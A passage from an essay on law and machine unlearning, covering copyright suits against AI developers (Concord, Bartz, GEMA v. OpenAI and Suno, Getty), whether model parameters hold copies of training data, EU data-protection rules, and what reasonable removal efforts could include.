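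Judge Lee denied the publishers' request for an injunction about training on 25 March 2025. In *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, an article for a law firm, Li points to the scope and vagueness of the request. Li thinks unlearning is still far from a viable remedy because there are no clear and manageable terms for an injunction, not because it is technically infeasible. The two problems are hard to separate, because a judge cannot write clear terms for removing a song from a model unless someone can specify which quotations, translations and parodies count as the song.

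Both sides have since asked Judge Lee to rule on the main issues without a trial. The publishers claim that Anthropic copied the lyrics of 499 songs to train Claude, that Claude reproduced them on request, and that Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic says it has long used guardrails and later strengthened them, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). It also argues that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs at issue.

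At a hearing on 21 October 2026, Judge Lee suggested that "mash-up" lyrics from Claude might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. If so, a guardrail that blocked everything resembling a known lyric would also block some lawful outputs. She had not ruled by 24 October. At a later hearing, she complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports.

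The plaintiffs in Bartz v. Anthropic complained instead that Anthropic had downloaded their books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026 in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books before costs and fees. At the statutory rates Samuelson gives, damages for the same books could have ranged from about $362 million to $72 billion.

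Anthropic must also destroy the original pirated files and any copies made from them, according to the Association of American Publishers' *AAP Welcomes Court's Final Settlement Approval in Bartz v. Anthropic*. Courthouse News reports that the deadline is 30 days after final judgment. Two groups of lawyers and a class member filed appeals in August, which could delay payments to authors, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

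This is ordinary deletion of stored files. Anthropic stated in the settlement that no part of either pirate library was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. If that is right, destroying the files will not change those models. One objector wanted Anthropic to delete its AI models as well, but the judge held that this went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. That ruling does not settle whether a court could order model destruction after a trial.

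Destroying the files is meant to end Anthropic's possession of pirated copies, which a filter on Claude's answers could not have done, but it does not affect what Claude may write. The class members gave up their claims over past copying of the listed books as inputs, but kept any claims about outputs and about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onward. An author who finds long passages of a book in Claude's answers can therefore still sue, and might ask for guardrails like those in Concord.

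## Whether a trained model contains the data, and how much effort the law should require

Suppose a developer trains a model on a song and then adds a filter that stops the model from reciting it. If the parameters hold a copy of the song, the developer still has that copy, and loading the model onto another server makes a new one, so the filter doesn't remove any breach of copyright. If the parameters hold no copy, copyright law applies only to the training set and the outputs, and a good filter may be all that the copyright owner can ask for after training. The same question arises for personal data, because a right to erasure can cover a model only if the model contains data about the person.

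Cooper and colleagues don't try to settle this question. In the 2025 version, they leave parameters out of their discussion of copyright and treat the reach of Article 17 as unresolved. This limits the practical use of their advice that developers match the method to the legal demand, because nobody can do that with confidence until courts decide what the law requires of the model itself.

### The case that a model can hold a copy

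Cooper and Grimmelmann, two of the paper's authors, had already argued for one side in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024). Under their definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Learning an author's style or the facts in an article does not count. The reconstruction can use any means, including ones that bypass the chatbot, so a filter does not affect whether the model has memorized something.

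Mitchell and co-authors use "regurgitation" for a near-exact copy that appears in an output and "extraction" for a user's deliberate effort to get one. Memorization happens during training, and regurgitation only reveals it. They conclude that a model that has memorized a work is a "copy" of it under US copyright law. They take no position on whether the copy infringes, which could depend on fair use.

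Their opponents see the model as a neutral tool and blame the user for any copying. OpenAI made this argument after The New York Times showed GPT-4 continuing its articles for hundreds of words with only scattered changes, calling the newspaper's prompts misuse. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that anyone could find the same article in a toothpick by measuring its length precisely enough, converting the number to binary and translating the result into English.

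As the joke suggests, a sufficiently elaborate procedure can get any text out of any object, but with the toothpick, all the information is in the procedure. When the Times gave GPT-4 the opening of an article, the model produced the rest, which was not in the prompt. The less a user has to supply to get a long passage, the harder it is to attribute the copying to the user.

Researchers can measure this. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 17 models whose parameters anyone can download. They divided books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), gave a model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

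p = Pr(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × Pr(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × Pr(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

This test is demanding because it multiplies 50 probabilities. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 80% would reproduce the passage about once in 70,000 tries. To have a 50% chance of reproducing the whole passage, it would need to average about 98.6% per token.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B passed the 50% mark for passages covering about 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The researchers later got it to generate nearly the whole book almost word for word from just the first few tokens of the opening chapter. But most of the models had not memorized most of the books.

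These results make it very hard to argue that models never contain their training data, but they also weaken the claim that a model contains everything it was trained on. The owner of a work would have to test for that work in a particular model. A low score would not prove that the work is absent, because the test detects only exact continuations of one kind of prompt. Results for a novel quoted all over the web are also weak evidence about personal data, because Susan's phone number might appear in the training data only once.

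### The Munich judgments

The strongest judicial support for Cooper and Grimmelmann's view comes from a Munich Regional Court judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025). On 11 November 2025, the court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, which had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs.

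OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were, without letting it search the web. It returned recognisable versions of all nine. Some of the prompts went to customised chatbots that the lawyers had instructed to act as experts on song lyrics, which made the test less neutral. But the instructions did not contain the lyrics, and the court ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex.

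OpenAI argued that users can provoke such outputs, and demonstrated this by giving the chatbot 13 small puzzles, such as multiplying six by six, whose answers spelled out lines from two of the songs. The court agreed that this was possible but found it very different from GEMA's short questions. The demonstration worked like Cowen's toothpick, because whoever wrote the puzzles had to know the lyrics already.

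Under German case law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that allows people to perceive it, directly or indirectly. The court found that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters and that a user could perceive them by entering a prompt. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of the original recording but is still a copy, and to a kind of JPEG that scatters information throughout the file. GEMA therefore did not have to identify which parameters held which song.

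The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and, separately, in its chatbot's answers. Each breach can bring a penalty of up to €250,000. A filter could satisfy the order about answers but not the one about models. According to the judgment, researchers had found no complete way to prevent models from generating memorized text or to keep it from users. The court left OpenAI to find a way to remove the copies and did not require it to use unlearning.

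EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court thought the exception covered copies made in assembling the training data but not the training of the model itself. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, both sides had suggested referring the questions of EU law to the Court of Justice, but the court declined. The summary lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, so the ruling is not final.

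GEMA won again in a case against the music generator Suno. On 31 July 2026, LG München I (2026) ordered Suno to stop storing in Germany five musical works and the chorus of a sixth "in the form of parameters or other data structures" (in translation). GEMA had argued that Suno's safeguards addressed only regurgitation, not memorization.

The evidence was somewhat weaker than in the OpenAI case. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's lyrics, title and musical style but no melody, and the court recognised the original compositions in the results. For one song they entered the same prompt 176 times, though another needed only four attempts. GEMA then chose the outputs that showed the copying most clearly. This selection exaggerates how often an ordinary user would get a copy, but it is a less serious objection to the finding that the model contains a copy, because a long melody is unlikely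 to appear by chance even in 176 attempts.

### The case that a model holds no copy

The Hamburg data protection authority argued the opposite for personal data in a July 2024 discussion paper. A language model stores tokens, often fragments of words, and numerical relationships between them. A fragment such as "Sus" contains no information about Susan, unlike a customer number, which identifies one person. On this view, when a chatbot states a fact about her, it puts the statement together at that moment. The authority accepted that attackers can sometimes recover training data but thought the effort required might be too great for the data to count as legally identifiable. It concluded that people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs but cannot demand that data be erased from the model.

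This is a good description of most of what a model learns, and nobody will be able to retrieve anything specific about most people. But it fails as a general rule, because information can be retrievable even when its separate pieces mean nothing. The letters in an encrypted address book reveal nothing about Susan, for example, but anyone with the key can read her number.

In November 2025, the English High Court ruled in Getty Images v Stability AI that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about the model's training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that Stability AI had imported an infringing copy into the UK, namely the model itself. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that an infringing copy could be intangible but had to contain a copy of the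 work, or to have contained one at some point. She found that Stable Diffusion's parameters had never stored the photographs. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

The Suno judgment conflicts with the Getty judgment more narrowly than The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) suggests in describing the two as directly contradictory. Getty did not argue that the parameters stored its photographs, whereas GEMA built its cases on proof that the models had reproduced particular songs. In the OpenAI case, the Munich judges said that legal scholars disagree about copies in models partly because they assume different facts. An English court that saw the Harry Potter results might still hold that probabilities are not a copy, but the High Court did not have to decide that.

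### A case-by-case test for personal data

Europe's data protection authorities took a middle position. Ireland's authority asked their joint body, the European Data Protection Board, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The Board answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It thinks personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reveal that data. Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice.

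For other models, authorities must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract training data about a person directly from the model or obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A developer that claims its model is anonymous must supply evidence.

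This seems a better rule than Hamburg's because it depends on what people can get out of a model. Under it, developers could also use unlearning to bring a model outside the GDPR, a use that Cooper and colleagues do not discuss. The EDPB considers that if a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the GDPR would no longer apply to running it, although authorities could still punish the original training.

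A filter would rarely be enough for that, since it leaves the parameters unchanged. The Board lists output filters, along with later training to remove or suppress personal data, among the measures that can help a developer show that its interest in using the data outweighs people's rights. But it describes these measures as additions to what the law already requires, and it does not treat a filter as erasure.

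### What a reasonable effort would include

Cooper and colleagues want judges and regulators to ask for reasonable best efforts instead of perfect results. For example, a regulator might expect a company to remove specific data from a model and suppress related information in its outputs. If the company did both, the regulator would not seek a massive fine over an output that still resembled the information. In privacy cases, Cooper and colleagues expect the test of reasonable effort to include how hard it is to extract the information afterwards, which specialists would judge by attacking the system.

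The main argument for this standard is that the alternative may be impossible to meet. Mitchell and co-authors compare generative AI to the personal computer, because nobody can build a computer that can be used for everything except breaking the law. A toaster can't be used to design a bioweapon because it can do little besides make toast. If the law required a guarantee that a model will never produce certain content, a developer could comply only by severely limiting the model or withdrawing it.

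European regulators already have a similar standard, but it governs the remedy rather than the right. When an authority finds that a developer broke the law, the EDPB lets it weigh the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, and whether a measure is technically and financially feasible. The authority can fine the developer, temporarily restrict use of the data, or order the developer to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, it can order erasure of the whole dataset or the model, if this is proportionate, and it may consider that the developer could retrain the model instead. A developer that broke the law may therefore avoid the harshest order because it did what it could.

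The standard would also suit AI companies. Many of the authors worked at Google or Microsoft, and the extended version lists later moves to OpenAI, Anthropic and, in Mitchell's case, Meta. Google's policy site lists the paper. These connections don't show why the authors hold their view, and the academic lawyers among them signed the same text.

A more serious worry is that what counts as "reasonable" effort depends on when the effort begins. Removing data from a finished model is hard partly because of how the developer built it. Cooper and Grimmelmann themselves stress that how much a model memorizes depends on choices about the data and the training process. A court that considered only what a company could do after a complaint would reward the company that had made removal hardest.

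A court could expect developers to take some practical steps earlier on. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises a meeting of academic experts and data protection regulators that the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, held on 17 July 2025. The experts, who included Cooper and another co-author of the unlearning paper, suggested training first on safe material and adding riskier data later. A developer that saved a version of the model before each addition could then retrain from that version. Removing duplicates from the training data may also reduce memorization, although models sometimes memorize a text because it is unusual rather than repeated.

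### Whether the methods are improving

The case for tolerance rests partly on a forecast by Cooper and colleagues, who think unlearning methods are unlikely to improve significantly "anytime soon". This is consistent with practice in 2025, when the experts at the roundtable agreed that developers were not yet routinely using either exact or approximate unlearning. Most relied on filters instead. The experts also doubted that developers would save up deletion requests for the next full retraining, as some researchers have proposed. Removing a lot of data can make a model worse at unrelated tasks, and developers may increasingly update an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

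Research since then has been more mixed. The 2026 study of literary style described earlier suggests that unlearning methods are getting better at stopping verbatim copying but are still poor at stopping looser forms of copying.

That distinction matters for the dispute about copies because Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition covers only near-exact copies. A method that truly erased the wording would remove the copy even if the model could still summarise the plot. The forecast may therefore be too pessimistic about the narrow task set by the Munich orders, and about right for a general solution. The forecast is also the least secure part of Mitchell and co-authors' argument, since it is a guess about the speed of research. Their point that someone must first decide what to remove would still hold after a technical breakthrough.

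There is no proof that the wording has gone from the parameters as well as from the outputs. Gray and Smith report that the right check depends on the aim. A developer worried about copyright might look for exact repetition, while one protecting a person's privacy should look for the facts in any wording. One expert pointed out that such tests can only estimate how often a system behaves as it should, not give a definite yes or no.

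If testers draw 1,000 prompts at random from those that users might enter and see no leak, they can be 95% confident that the true leak rate is below about 0.3%. A million similar prompts could still produce up to about 3,000 leaks. The calculation also assumes ordinary users, but an attacker looks for the prompts that the testers missed.

People can bypass filters, which is why at least one expert at the roundtable argued that what a model stores matters regardless of what it normally outputs. The argument is strongest for open-weight models such as Llama, because their developers cannot make people who download them use filters, or replace those copies when a better unlearning method appears. For these models, a reasonable effort has to mean work on the training data and the parameters before release. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can repair a filter when someone finds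 a way around it, so accepting suppression is more reasonable there, at least when the complaint is about outputs.
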